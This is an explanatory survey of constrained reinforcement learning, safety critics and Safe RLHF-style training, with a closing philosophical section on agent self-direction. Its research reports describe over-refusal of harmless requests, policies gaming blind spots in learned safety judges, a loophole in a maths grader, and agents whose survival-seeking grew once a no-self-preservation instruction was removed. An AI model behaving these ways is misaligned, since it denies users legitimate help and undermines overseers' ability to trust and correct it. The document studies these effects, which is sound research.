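The multiplier's step size matters a great deal, and designers usually find it by trial and error. Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*, use a meta-gradient to tune it during training. The inner loop updates the agent's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ using the current step size. The outer loop then evaluates $\theta'$ on a separate objective $J'$ and works out how a slightly different step size would have changed the result:

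$$\frac{\partial J'}{\partial \eta} = \frac{\partial J'}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{\partial \theta'}{\partial \eta}$$

The outer loop moves $\eta$ in the direction that improves $J'$. For the delivery robot, this would mean adjusting the step size of 50 while the ordinary multiplier update continued to set the penalty for a violation. The inner loop trains the agent on rewards and costs weighted by the multiplier, and the outer loop evaluates the resulting agent. Researchers wrote the outer objective, the cost function and the limit, so the outer loop automates the tuning of $\eta$ without giving the agent a new standard to meet.

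### Learning a critic that adapts quickly

An outer loop can also prepare a safety critic for new conditions. A legged robot that loses power in one joint may fall after movements that used to be safe. The critic's predictions are then out of date, even though the definition of a fall is the same. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna et al., 2021) trains a critic on records from several environments so that it can adapt to another one with little data.

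For each environment $j$, the inner loop takes one learning step on that environment's records $D_j$. The outer loop measures the adapted critic's error and changes the starting parameters $\psi$ to reduce it:

$$\psi'_j = \psi - \alpha_1 \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, D_j), \qquad \psi \leftarrow \psi - \alpha_2 \sum_j \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi'_j, D_j)$$

MESA trains a critic to become accurate after a small adjustment, even if it is not the most accurate beforehand. Ordinary training on the combined records would instead optimize one critic to fit every environment reasonably well. MESA then adapts its critic to a small set of records from the new environment and pairs it with a recovery policy, as in Recovery RL, while the agent learns its task.

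The inner loop adapts the critic using recorded movements and violation labels, and the outer loop scores the accuracy of the adapted critic's predictions. People defined what counted as a violation and used the same definition in every environment. They also chose the environments, which affects the kinds of change the critic can handle.

In five simulated tasks, MESA reduced violations in the new environment by up to half compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance. The advantage was largest in the two tasks where a legged robot had a disabled joint. In two navigation tasks, a critic trained on the combined records did nearly as well, probably because similar behaviour was safe in every environment.

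MESA's small datasets were still sizable. For one of the legged robots, the data from the new environment covered 40,000 steps and included about 2,400 violations, all of which happened before the agent started its task. A quarter of that data worked almost as well, but an eighth did not. The same robot also did better with MESA than with combined training when its joints were only partly weakened, although the training data contained only complete joint failures.

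### Learned instincts

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020), Grbic and Risi give an agent a policy network, which learns during the agent's lifetime, and an instinct network, which stays fixed. The instinct network can modify the policy's noisy exploratory actions to keep the agent away from danger. In the outer loop, an evolutionary algorithm develops the instinct network's weights together with the policy's starting weights, so that the policy can learn new goals quickly and safely.

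During an agent's lifetime, its policy learns from reinforcement while its instinct network stays fixed. The outer loop scores whole lifetimes and keeps the variants that do best. Rats similarly have an instinct to avoid a compound in carnivore urine, without having to learn the danger. The comparison is useful but limited, because researchers wrote the agent's scoring rule and built its hazards, while nobody wrote a scoring rule for the rats' evolution.

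The instinct network works much like a safety filter, so a low violation rate with the network attached does not show that the policy itself has learned to avoid violations. Nested loops also require a lot of computation, because the outer loop has to run many lifetimes of learning to compare its candidates. *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021) extends the instinct approach with a pre-trained network that transfers between tasks. The network must not be too restrictive, or it will block the exploration the policy needs to learn a new task.

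## Learned constraints in language model training

Developers can train a chatbot the way they train a constrained robot, with a reward, a cost, a limit and an outer loop. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) describes this as a CMDP in which the state is the text so far, including the user's messages, and each action adds the next token. A designer can also treat a whole reply as one action. No simple program can check whether a reply is harmful, so the cost comes from a constraint model trained on human or AI judgements.

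The standard training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses only a reward. People compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to score highly on the reward model. A penalty discourages the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. If people judge helpfulness and harm together, the trade-off between them is implicit in their choices, and the designer can't adjust it afterwards.

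### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a constrained problem by collecting judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A full answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful, so a single ranking would force annotators to weigh helpfulness against harm.

In Safe RLHF, annotators first label each reply as safe or unsafe. A safe reply must pose no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, privacy violation and self-harm. The annotators then rank the replies to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall ranking.

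#### The cost model and its zero point

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings, and the cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful reply and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)$$

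Here $C$ is the cost score, $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful reply and $-1$ for a harmless one, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

The first term trains the model to rank the replies. Alone, it would leave the zero point arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score changes none of the differences. The other two terms push the scores of harmful replies above zero and those of harmless replies below it. A score of 2 then corresponds to a probability of $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88, that the reply is harmful. Dai and colleagues describe zero as the score of an imaginary reply on the boundary between harmful and harmless.

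The outer loop needs this zero point because a ranking can't show whether a policy is within its limit. In tests, the cost models ordered 74% to 76% of pairs correctly. They correctly classified 96% of replies as safe or unsafe in the first round of training and about 85% in the next two, after the researchers added prompts designed to provoke harm. Using a plain safety classifier as the cost signal instead improved harmlessness much less.

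#### The multiplier

Ideally, no reply would score above zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for every reply, so Safe RLHF limits the average score instead:

$$J_C = \mathbb{E}[C(y)] + d \le 0$$

The designers required an average score of at most 0 in the first round and at most −3 in the second and third. An average lets very safe replies make up for harmful ones. For example, nine replies that score −4 and one that scores +6 average −3, which meets the later limit even though one reply in ten is harmful.

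The outer loop applies the dual update to the logarithm of the multiplier, which keeps the multiplier positive:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha\, \lambda_k\, J_C$$

With $\lambda = 1$ and the step size of 0.04 used in later rounds, an excess of 2 raises the multiplier to about 1.08, and a shortfall of 2 lowers it to about 0.92. The system estimates $J_C$ from a moving average of recent cost scores.

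The cost model, which serves as the constraint model, scores only the finished reply. The learning algorithm, PPO, estimates how each token changes the expected reward and cost, so it can trace a good or bad score to words early in the reply. That estimate is the closest counterpart to a robot's safety critic.

#### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot that gave harmful replies to 53% of their evaluation prompts. In each round they generated replies, had annotators judge them, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the policy. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the prompts that still produced harmful replies.

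After three rounds, annotators judged 2.45% of replies harmful. When human evaluators compared the final model with Alpaca-7B on the same prompts, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

The fall from 53% to 2.45% reflects three rounds of new data as well as the adjustable multiplier. The comparison with fixed weights on the cost is a better test of the multiplier. Dai and colleagues tried seven weights from 0.01 to 100, and GPT-4 judged the replies. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more favoured one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF.

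### Correcting or removing the cost model

A cost model can rank every reply correctly and still misjudge their average cost. Suppose four replies have true costs of 0, 1, 2 and 37, which average 10. A model that scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3 ranks them correctly but gives an average of 1.5. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, argue that Safe RLHF-style cost models tend to make this error. True costs often have a long tail of severe cases, because one accident leads to others, but the models learn a more symmetric distribution.

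Their remedy changes the label term for unsafe examples from $\log \sigma(C)$ to $\log \sigma(C - \delta)$. The model then has to score unsafe examples well above zero, which stretches the upper tail. On three simulated robot navigation tasks, policies trained with the standard cost model always exceeded the true limit. On one task, the cost was 27.0 against a limit of 20. Policies trained with the new cost model met the limit on all three tasks and lowered the cost on that one to 18.5. A $\delta$ of 1 worked best, and 2 made the policy too cautious.

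In a preliminary language test on Llama-3.2-1B, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, the method had a win rate of 82.1% for harmlessness, compared with 76.5% for Safe RLHF. The win rates for helpfulness were 80.7% and 79.4%. Li and colleagues assume that human feedback contains no noise or inconsistency, although Safe RLHF's annotators disagreed on about a third of safety judgements.

Other successors drop the cost model and reinforcement learning altogether. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of replies by making the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, start from a reward $r$ with a penalty $K$ for any reply labelled unsafe. With $s = 1$ for unsafe replies and 0 for safe ones, the best policy satisfies

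$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\; e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}\; e^{-K(s_1 - s_2)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model and $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the policy close to it. Suppose two replies are equally helpful and were equally likely to begin with. If $K/\beta$ is 3, the unsafe one should end up about a twentieth as likely as the safe one. Training adjusts the model until its ratios match those implied by the labelled pairs.

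A very large penalty makes this calculation unstable, so BSO edits the data instead. It swaps the two replies if annotators preferred an unsafe one to a safe one, and drops the pair if both are unsafe. SafeDPO, an earlier method, is a special case of BSO. On models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, BSO scored higher than Safe RLHF and SafeDPO on helpfulness and produced a larger share of harmless replies.

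The evaluation used the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project, so errors in that cost model could still affect the comparison. BSO also brings back a penalty that the designer must choose. A penalty of 30 worked best on the smaller model. At 40 and above, the model avoided risky replies excessively, yet the share of harmless replies fell.

Theoretical work has examined guarantees that Safe RLHF lacks. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to meet its limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) focuses on the final policy because developers release that policy, not an average over training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*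 (2026) requires every policy run during training to meet the limits, including the slightly altered policies used to gather feedback. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) covers conversations with no fixed end.

A developer can also apply the trade-off when the language model generates text, leaving the model itself unchanged. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) samples several replies and picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting its cost times a multiplier. Finding the multiplier is a simple one-dimensional problem. The results approached those of methods that retrain the model.

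### Constraints from text demonstrations

Chua and colleagues learn constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour rather than from rankings. For instance, a good dialogue might contain a correct answer to a question, and a bad one might contain a wrong answer and an insult to the user. Their full framework infers a reward and several constraints, but their experiment fixed the reward and learned one constraint.

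The experiment used a five-by-five grid, described to the agent only in sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)". The agent had to reach the far corner without entering a danger zone, and a second danger zone appeared partway through training. The constraint model learned to output 0 for steps from safe runs and 1 for steps from unsafe ones. The table shows results for agents built on DistilBERT, a small language model, after the second zone appeared.

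| Constraint | Safe arrivals | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 2.18 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 20% | 0 |
| Written by hand | 90% | 0.04 |

The learned constraint eliminated violations, but the agent seldom reached the goal. The average and spread of its success rate over ten trials are consistent with complete success in two trials and complete failure in eight. The labels may partly explain this, because they mark every step of an unsafe run as a violation, including harmless steps towards the goal. The hand-written constraint led to far more success with almost as few violations, so the task itself does not explain the failures.

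### A critic that finds the offending words

*Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a safety critic that also locates the harmful span in a reply, which a single score for the whole reply doesn't do. The policy learns to retract that span and continue writing.

Suppose the policy writes a page of correct code and then a 12-token insulting comment. It next outputs a marker for the type of violation, followed by a command to go back 12 tokens. A separate program deletes the comment from the user's view, using a short delay to act in time. The policy then continues from the code. Some earlier methods restarted the whole reply, and another repeated the harmful passage before rewriting it.

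#### How the policy learns to retract

Training begins with 300,000 constructed examples. For each one, the researchers insert a harmful passage at a plausible point in a safe reply, then train the model to issue the right command and resume the original text. They have the original reply, so they know how far back the model should go and what should follow.

Reinforcement learning then works on the policy's own mistakes. The critic reads each finished output and determines the reward:

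| What the policy did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply with no retraction | +1 |
| Retracted a violation and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Retracted a violation but continued badly | −0.2 |
| Retracted harmless text | −0.5 |
| Left a violation in place | −1 |

The policy gets the same reward for successfully retracting harmful text as for never writing it, so it has little incentive to avoid violations that it can reliably retract.

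This critic evaluates text that the policy has already written, whereas a robot's safety critic has to predict what will follow from an action because the robot can't undo a fall. Evaluating finished text is simpler, and it works because the system can withhold the text before anyone reads it.

#### Results, with a good critic and a weaker one

Sel and colleagues checked the critic on 100 cases they wrote by hand. With three prompts, its accuracy was 97.6%, 97.6% and 98.0%. They classed 43 violations as high severity, 38 as medium and 19 as low. These add up to 100, so every case apparently contained a violation, and the test provides little evidence about false alarms.

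The main tests used five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded, first on their own and then with harmful text inserted partway through the reply.

| Training | Plain requests | Planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction training | 24–28% | 68–81% |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 22–25% | 61–72% |
| Constructed retraction examples only | 14–17% | 3–6% |
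| Retraction examples and reinforcement learning | 1–2% | 3–7% |

Training the model on constructed examples of retraction was enough to stop most planted attacks. On plain requests, where the model produced the violations itself, the improvement came from reinforcement learning. Scores on four tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within 0.3 points of the original scores. Those tests don't include harmless questions that sound dangerous, so they don't measure unnecessary caution.

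The researchers then blocked the retraction command in a trained model. The success rate of plain requests rose from 1% to 18%, close to the 22% for reinforcement learning without retraction. As expected from the equal rewards, the policy had mostly learned to correct violations and had learned much less about avoiding them.

Policies trained with a weaker critic, which had 82% accuracy on the same 100 cases, had success rates of 2% to 4% on plain requests, compared with 1% to 2% for those trained with the better critic. Results on planted text were about the same. Training averages over many judgements, so scattered errors can partly cancel out. But if a critic's errors always favour the same kind of harmful reply, training can make such replies more common.

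### Optimising against a learned judge

A learned judge can overestimate or underestimate the cost of an answer. Suppose a helpful answer to a harmless medical question earns a reward of 3, and a refusal earns 0 at no cost. If the judge wrongly gives the answer a cost of 1, a multiplier of 2 still favours answering, but a multiplier of 4 favours refusal. Training then produces over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. If the judge wrongly gives a harmful answer a cost of 0, no multiplier will discourage that answer.

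In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured both effects with Jev, a commercial model that returns the probability that a reply is harmful. Before training, they tested it on human-labelled replies. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies as safe and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Two other safety classifiers confidently missed 15 and 16 of the same 30 replies. If its errors had been independent of Jev's, the first of these classifiers would have confidently missed about three.

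#### Harm moves to where the judge is blind

Lee and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with Jev as the judge. Each model wrote eight replies to each harmful prompt, and training favoured the replies that scored above the average of the eight. A separate classifier, not used in the reward, counted the harmful replies that Jev had passed with high confidence.

When the reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm, harmful replies that Jev missed became rarer in all 11 runs, and clearly rarer in seven. In the main Llama run, they fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of replies to harmful prompts. Harm that Jev could detect usually fell faster, so Jev missed a growing share of the harm that remained.

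The outcome changed when the researchers converted the same probability to a pass or fail, with full reward for anything below 0.5. Confidently passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two Llama runs. The success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, still fell from 29% to about 17%, so someone who checked only that benchmark would have approved the reward. Pass-or-fail scoring also made it more common for all eight replies in a group to receive the same reward, which left the model nothing to learn from that group. This happened in 92% of groups, compared with 70% to 75% when the reward used probabilities.

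Another judge, WildGuard, had a more recognisable weakness. In one run, harmful replies that it confidently passed rose from 0.95% to 2.01%, as measured by a second reference model. Most of the replies behind the increase refused at first and then supplied what the user had asked for. The first reference model missed most of them, and nobody checked them by hand.

Human checks of the Jev runs suggest that automated counts overstate how many harmful replies Jev passes. Of the replies that Jev confidently passed but the reference classifier flagged, people judged only 13.3% harmful, and the two annotators often disagreed. These checks covered the probability reward, so people have not confirmed the increase under pass-or-fail scoring. Adding a stronger judge helped little, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of ten confidently passed replies that people judged harmful.

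A policy can exploit a weakness in its judge only after encountering it by chance. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studied judges of mathematics answers, including one built to accept any answer outside the usual answer box. A policy that already sometimes used this format began to exploit the judge at step 150, after about 300 accepted examples. A policy that did not already use the format produced it only five times in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit it. These results show which replies training favours, but other experiments are needed to test whether a model has come to seek its grader's approval.

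#### Refusing harmless requests

The probability reward greatly reduced harmful replies in both of Lee and colleagues' models, but its effect on refusals of harmless requests differed between the two. The table gives the success rate of HarmBench requests and the refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of acceptable requests that sound dangerous. Each condition had two runs.

| Model and reward | Harmful requests that succeed | Acceptable requests refused |
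|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 29% | 29% |
| Llama, probability reward | 4%, 15% | 26%, 16% |
| Llama, with helpfulness reward | 2%, 3% | 43%, 23% |
| Qwen before training | 24% | 18% |
| Qwen, probability reward | 5%, 5% | 48%, 77% |
| Qwen, with helpfulness reward | 3%, 12% | 70%, 27% |

Qwen's refusals rose steeply even though the reward penalised refusals on harmless training prompts. The two Qwen runs with the probability reward were equally resistant to harmful requests, but one refused 77% of the acceptable requests and the other 48%. The additional refusals therefore brought no measurable gain in safety. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models trained to answer questions about images, classes over-refusal as reward hacking because the model gains reward without doing what the task requires.

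With a helpfulness reward applied only to harmless prompts, evaluators preferred the trained Llama model's answers over the original's in 53% to 59% of comparisons, compared with 23% to 34% with the probability reward alone. The helpfulness reward did not reliably reduce over-refusal, which rose in both Llama runs and one of the two Qwen runs. Lee and colleagues list refusals on borderline prompts as an open problem.

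## In what sense a constrained agent directs itself

After training, the Qwen models refused harmless requests without anyone stopping each reply. A robot can likewise halt at a ledge with no operator watching. In both cases the restraint looks like the system's own, but writers on agency use "own" in at least three senses:

- The agent evaluates its own behaviour, without waiting for an outside verdict.
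- The agent sets the standards by which it evaluates itself.
- The agent maintains itself, so that its activity keeps it in existence.

A system can meet one of these conditions without the others. The delivery robot evaluates its routes by a limit somebody else chose, while a bacterium keeps itself alive without choosing any standard.

### Two questions about any artificial system

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* considers, for several kinds of AI, whether the system evaluates its own behaviour and where the criteria come from.

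| Kind of system | How it evaluates its own behaviour | Source of the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | it doesn't; an outside signal shows whether an output is right | human labels |
| Symbolic planning | it checks whether a goal condition holds, usually yes or no | goals specified in advance |
| Feedback control | it measures its distance from a target at each moment | the designer's target |
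| Reinforcement learning | it judges stretches of behaviour, including delayed effects | the reward function |
| Intrinsic motivation | it judges behaviour by signals such as its own learning progress | less rigidly fixed in advance, but not yet the agent's own organisation |

The paper puts large language models in the first row, which seems too sweeping. The models that Sel and colleagues trained to retract harmful text could flag their own violations without an outside signal at the time. They had learned to do this from a critic's rewards, so they belong in the fourth row.

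### The argument from the labels

The case against taking a constrained agent's apparent self-direction at face value has three premises:

1. A trained safety critic lets the agent judge an action before any outside signal arrives, so its restraint looks like its own.
2. Training fitted the critic to a failure indicator and a limit that people wrote.
3. If people had written a different indicator or limit, training would have produced a different restraint.

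The agent therefore evaluates itself by a standard it did not set. The third premise rules out the possibility that the agent would have arrived at the same restraint whatever people wrote.

#### Two robots with opposite labels

Suppose two robots with identical bodies, networks and reward functions deliver parcels across a courtyard that is half grass and half paving. Neither surface harms the robots or slows them down. The failure indicator returns 1 on grass for the first robot and on paving for the second. After training, each robot's safety critic gives a score near 1 to any step onto the surface its indicator marks as failure, so the robots keep to opposite halves.

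Both robots satisfy the first premise, since each stops before its wheels touch the forbidden surface. Someone who saw only the first robot might guess that grass is slippery, but the second robot's behavior rules that out. The robots can judge steps but not their own critics, because only further labels could show that a score is wrong.

The second premise is documented. If a constraint model supplied the labels, they still trace back to people, who chose the demonstrations or judged the examples. Errors are an exception. If the first critic was trained on too little wet paving and scores it near 1, the robot will avoid wet paving although nobody wanted it to, and that restraint reflects neither the designers' standard nor one that the robot set.

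The two robots differ only in their labels, so they provide the comparison that the third premise requires. Some changes to a label or limit make no difference, though. If every parcel starts and ends on the paved side, the first robot might stay on paving without any label. Raising the delivery robot's failure limit from 0.2 to 0.3 would also change nothing, since it already takes the bridge on every trip. The argument requires only that some other indicator or limit would have produced a different restraint.

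#### A robot whose only constraint is its battery

A third robot's failure indicator returns 1 when the robot's battery is empty. This looks more like the robot's own standard, because an empty battery stops the robot regardless of how that state is labeled.

The first two premises hold as before. The third also holds, because designers could have marked any charge above 50% as a failure, and the robot would then have learned to keep its charge at or below 50%.

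The difference appears when the designers delete the labels. The courtyard robots then have no reason to prefer either surface, but the battery robot may still recharge, because it earns nothing once it has stopped. Suppose it earns 1 per step for deliveries and has enough charge for two more steps. It can make two deliveries and stop for good, or spend both steps reaching a charger and then deliver indefinitely. With a discount factor $\gamma$, recharging is better if

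$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma} > 1 + \gamma$$

This holds when $\gamma$ is above about 0.71. At 0.9, recharging is worth 8.1 and running flat is worth 1.9. At 0.5, the values are 0.5 and 1.5, so the best policy runs the battery flat. If the designer chooses a high enough discount factor, the robot can therefore learn to preserve itself without a label for it, but only as a means to more deliveries.

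### Evolution shaped animals too

The argument may seem to imply that animals don't direct themselves either. A different evolutionary history would have given deer different fears, yet few people would deny that a deer running from a wolf is directing itself.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, develop the comparison with evolution. Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show reward arriving from the environment. An animal's reward signals come from inside its body, for example from its dopamine system, so the paper treats all rewards as internal. Evolution then plays the part of an outer loop that selects the reward function:

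$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(h_r)\big]$$

Here $h_r$ is the history of an agent that learns from reward $r$ during its lifetime, $F$ is the fitness of that history, and the average is over a range of environments.

In one experiment, agents lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Fitness increased only when an agent was not hungry, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best fitness-only reward function also penalised thirst, and the best penalty was about 0.04. Larger penalties kept agents drinking when they should have been eating. The best agents therefore had a motive to avoid thirst that was not part of the fitness function.

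In a second experiment, agents could get food only by opening boxes, and in one version no food appeared during the first half of their lives. The best reward function made opening boxes rewarding in itself, so agents had already learned to open them by the time food appeared. Their early behaviour would look like play to an observer.

People still wrote the fitness function in both experiments. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) reduces the designer's influence further. Its simulated agents pass mutated reward functions to their children and die of hunger or old age, and no central procedure selects the best agents. Researchers still write the rules of birth and death, but not the final reward function.

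#### Origin and present control

The objection is right that an outside origin doesn't establish outside control now. If the policies and critics are frozen once training ends, the designers could swap the courtyard robots' labels and both robots would behave as before. But if a system's outer loop is still running, the requirements that people set can continue to affect its behaviour, as they did when Calvo-Fullana and colleagues kept updating the penalty for violations after deployment. Even a frozen robot differs from a deer, because designers can retrain the robot but nobody can rerun the deer's evolution.

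The conclusion still holds because it concerns only who set the standard. It also applies to deer, since no deer chose to fear wolves. But it does not follow that a robot or a deer lacks self-direction in every sense.

*Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues, 2021) describes how children take over their tutors' guidance and come to judge their own behaviour in similar terms. If standards learned from a parent can become a child's own, learning from others doesn't by itself disqualify the robot from directing itself. A more relevant difference may be that a child can later question the parent's rule. The robot's critic can revise its predictions of failure, but it cannot change what counts as failure.

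*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) defines a norm as a regularity that members of a community maintain by rewarding or punishing one another, and says that another community in similar conditions could have settled on a different one. The members must act as if something is at stake for them, but here too the origin does not matter, and the stake may come from genes, culture or training. By this definition, a lone robot that avoids grass has no norm, but a group of robots that penalised one another for crossing grass could have one, even if their stake came from training.

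### Moving the standard inside the agent

Some methods dispense with a reward for a particular task. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, defines an intrinsic reward as one computed only from what the agent observes during its lifetime. One example is empowerment, which measures how much the agent's choice of action can affect what happens next:

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a \mid s)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

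$I$ stands for mutual information, the amount that the action $A$ reveals about the next state $S'$. If a robot in open space can move reliably in four directions, its empowerment is $\log_2 4$, or 2 bits. In a corner, where two of the moves leave it in place, there are three possible outcomes and its empowerment falls to 1.58 bits. With a flat battery, there is only one outcome and its empowerment is 0. A robot that maximised empowerment over a long enough period would therefore tend to avoid corners and empty batteries, even without labels for either.

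A designer still chose the formula, and reversing its sign would make an otherwise identical robot head for corners. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue on these grounds that intrinsic motivation merely replaces one human-designed objective with another. They describe the standards of an agent with an engineer's reward function as "borrowed, not generated".

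Sigaud and colleagues go further with autotelic agents, which generate their own goals and learn to achieve them using their own learning signals. They accept that a fully autonomous agent that ignored human needs would be useless and might be dangerous, so they want people to be able to influence which goals an agent represents and pursues.

#### Rewards from the state of the body

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, define reward by the needs of the body. Each internal variable $h$, such as temperature or energy, has a set point $h^*$. The drive $d$ measures the distance from the set points, and reward is the reduction in drive. For a single variable, the simplest version is

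$$d(h) = |h^* - h|, \qquad r_t = d(h_t) - d(h_{t+1})$$

If a robot's set point is a charge of 80%, charging from 30% to 50% reduces the drive from 50 to 30 and earns a reward of 20. Charging from 80% to 100% earns a reward of −20. The value of charging depends on the robot's condition, as the value of food depends on hunger. Yoshida and colleagues write that such agents can learn without a reward system defined outside the body.

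That is true of where the system computes the reward, but in a robot a person chooses the set point. If the designer moves it to 20%, charging from 30% to 50% raises the drive from 10 to 30, and the reward becomes −20. Two robots with identical bodies but different set points could therefore learn opposite habits, as the courtyard robots did.

Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, combines bodily needs with a task. Variables such as energy, heat and strain on the motors each have a preferred range, and leaving the range incurs a cost $c_H$:

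$$r_t = r_{\text{task}} - \lambda\, c_H(v_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the list of internal variables and $\lambda$ sets their weight. Candia-Rivera suggests that task success may then be unable to compensate for a severe internal problem. But a fixed $\lambda$ makes this a fixed penalty, which a large enough task reward can outweigh, as with the fine for the self-driving car. Guaranteeing that the body takes priority would require a limit or a filter.

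The framework also lets internal state change how much the robot explores. A low battery could make the robot more cautious or make it explore more in search of power, depending on the designer's rule. Candia-Rivera acknowledges that designers impose the objectives of embodied AI from outside.

### Self-maintenance as the source of standards

Enactive writers such as Ezequiel Di Paolo hold that a standard belongs to an agent only if it arises from the agent's need to keep itself going. *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) sets out three conditions for agency that Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde proposed in 2009. The system must separate itself from its surroundings, this process must define what is good or bad for it, and the system must regulate its exchanges with the environment accordingly. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three.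 The paper adds that habits can also be a basis for agency, since a person also maintains a way of life.

*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) describes the second condition as the system itself determining its goals or norms. A bacterium determines its norms in the sense that what is good for it follows from how it is built, so this condition is closer to self-maintenance than to a deliberate choice of standards.

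Hamidi and Deacon reach a similar view by tracing rewards back to their source. An engineer gives an artificial agent its reward, while an animal's rewards may come from bodily set points, which in turn come from evolution. But evolution requires things that survive and reproduce, so it can't explain how the first of them arose. Hamidi and Deacon end the regress with a hypothetical chemical system made of two processes. In one, molecules speed up each other's production, and in the other, molecules assemble into a container around the first process. Each process would run down by itself, but together they rebuild the conditions that both need. Such a system can succeed or fail at persisting without anyone defining success for it.

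The battery robot falls short of this. It recharges a factory-made battery from a charger that somebody else maintains. If it runs flat, a person can recharge it a month later and find it intact, whereas a bacterium that stops maintaining itself falls apart. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* leaves open what self-maintenance would mean for a machine, but suggests maintaining battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence. These aims can conflict, since a robot could protect its charge while wearing out its motors.

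#### Agents that had to pay for their own running

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested a version of self-maintenance with six language-model agents. The agents had memory, internet access and a budget, and each call to the model cost money. The system treated running out of money as death. The agents had no assigned task and could try to earn money online.

None of the agents earned enough to keep running before its starting balance of $600 ran out. The researchers then introduced a basic income of $15 a day. After about twelve weeks, one agent had sold a book of its essays for $5. Masumori and colleagues observe that a language model that solves assigned problems well is much weaker at finding and solving the problems that would keep it running.

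The agents' interest in survival also had an outside source. The original system prompt included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. The researchers removed it and described the agents as artificial life, and self-initiated activity then rose steeply. Because they also made other changes, they can't separate the effect of the new description from behaviour that emerged by itself. People also wrote the rule that equated an empty budget with death, much as they wrote the battery robot's failure label.

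### Whether the behaviour would adapt

A causal account of agency ignores the origin of the standard and looks at how behaviour responds to change. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse on ice can go left or right. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75, and there is cheese on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right finds the cheese with probability

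$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

and going left finds it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters reverse the odds and the mouse learns of the change, it will go left. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not move if the pipe became wider, so it is not an agent.

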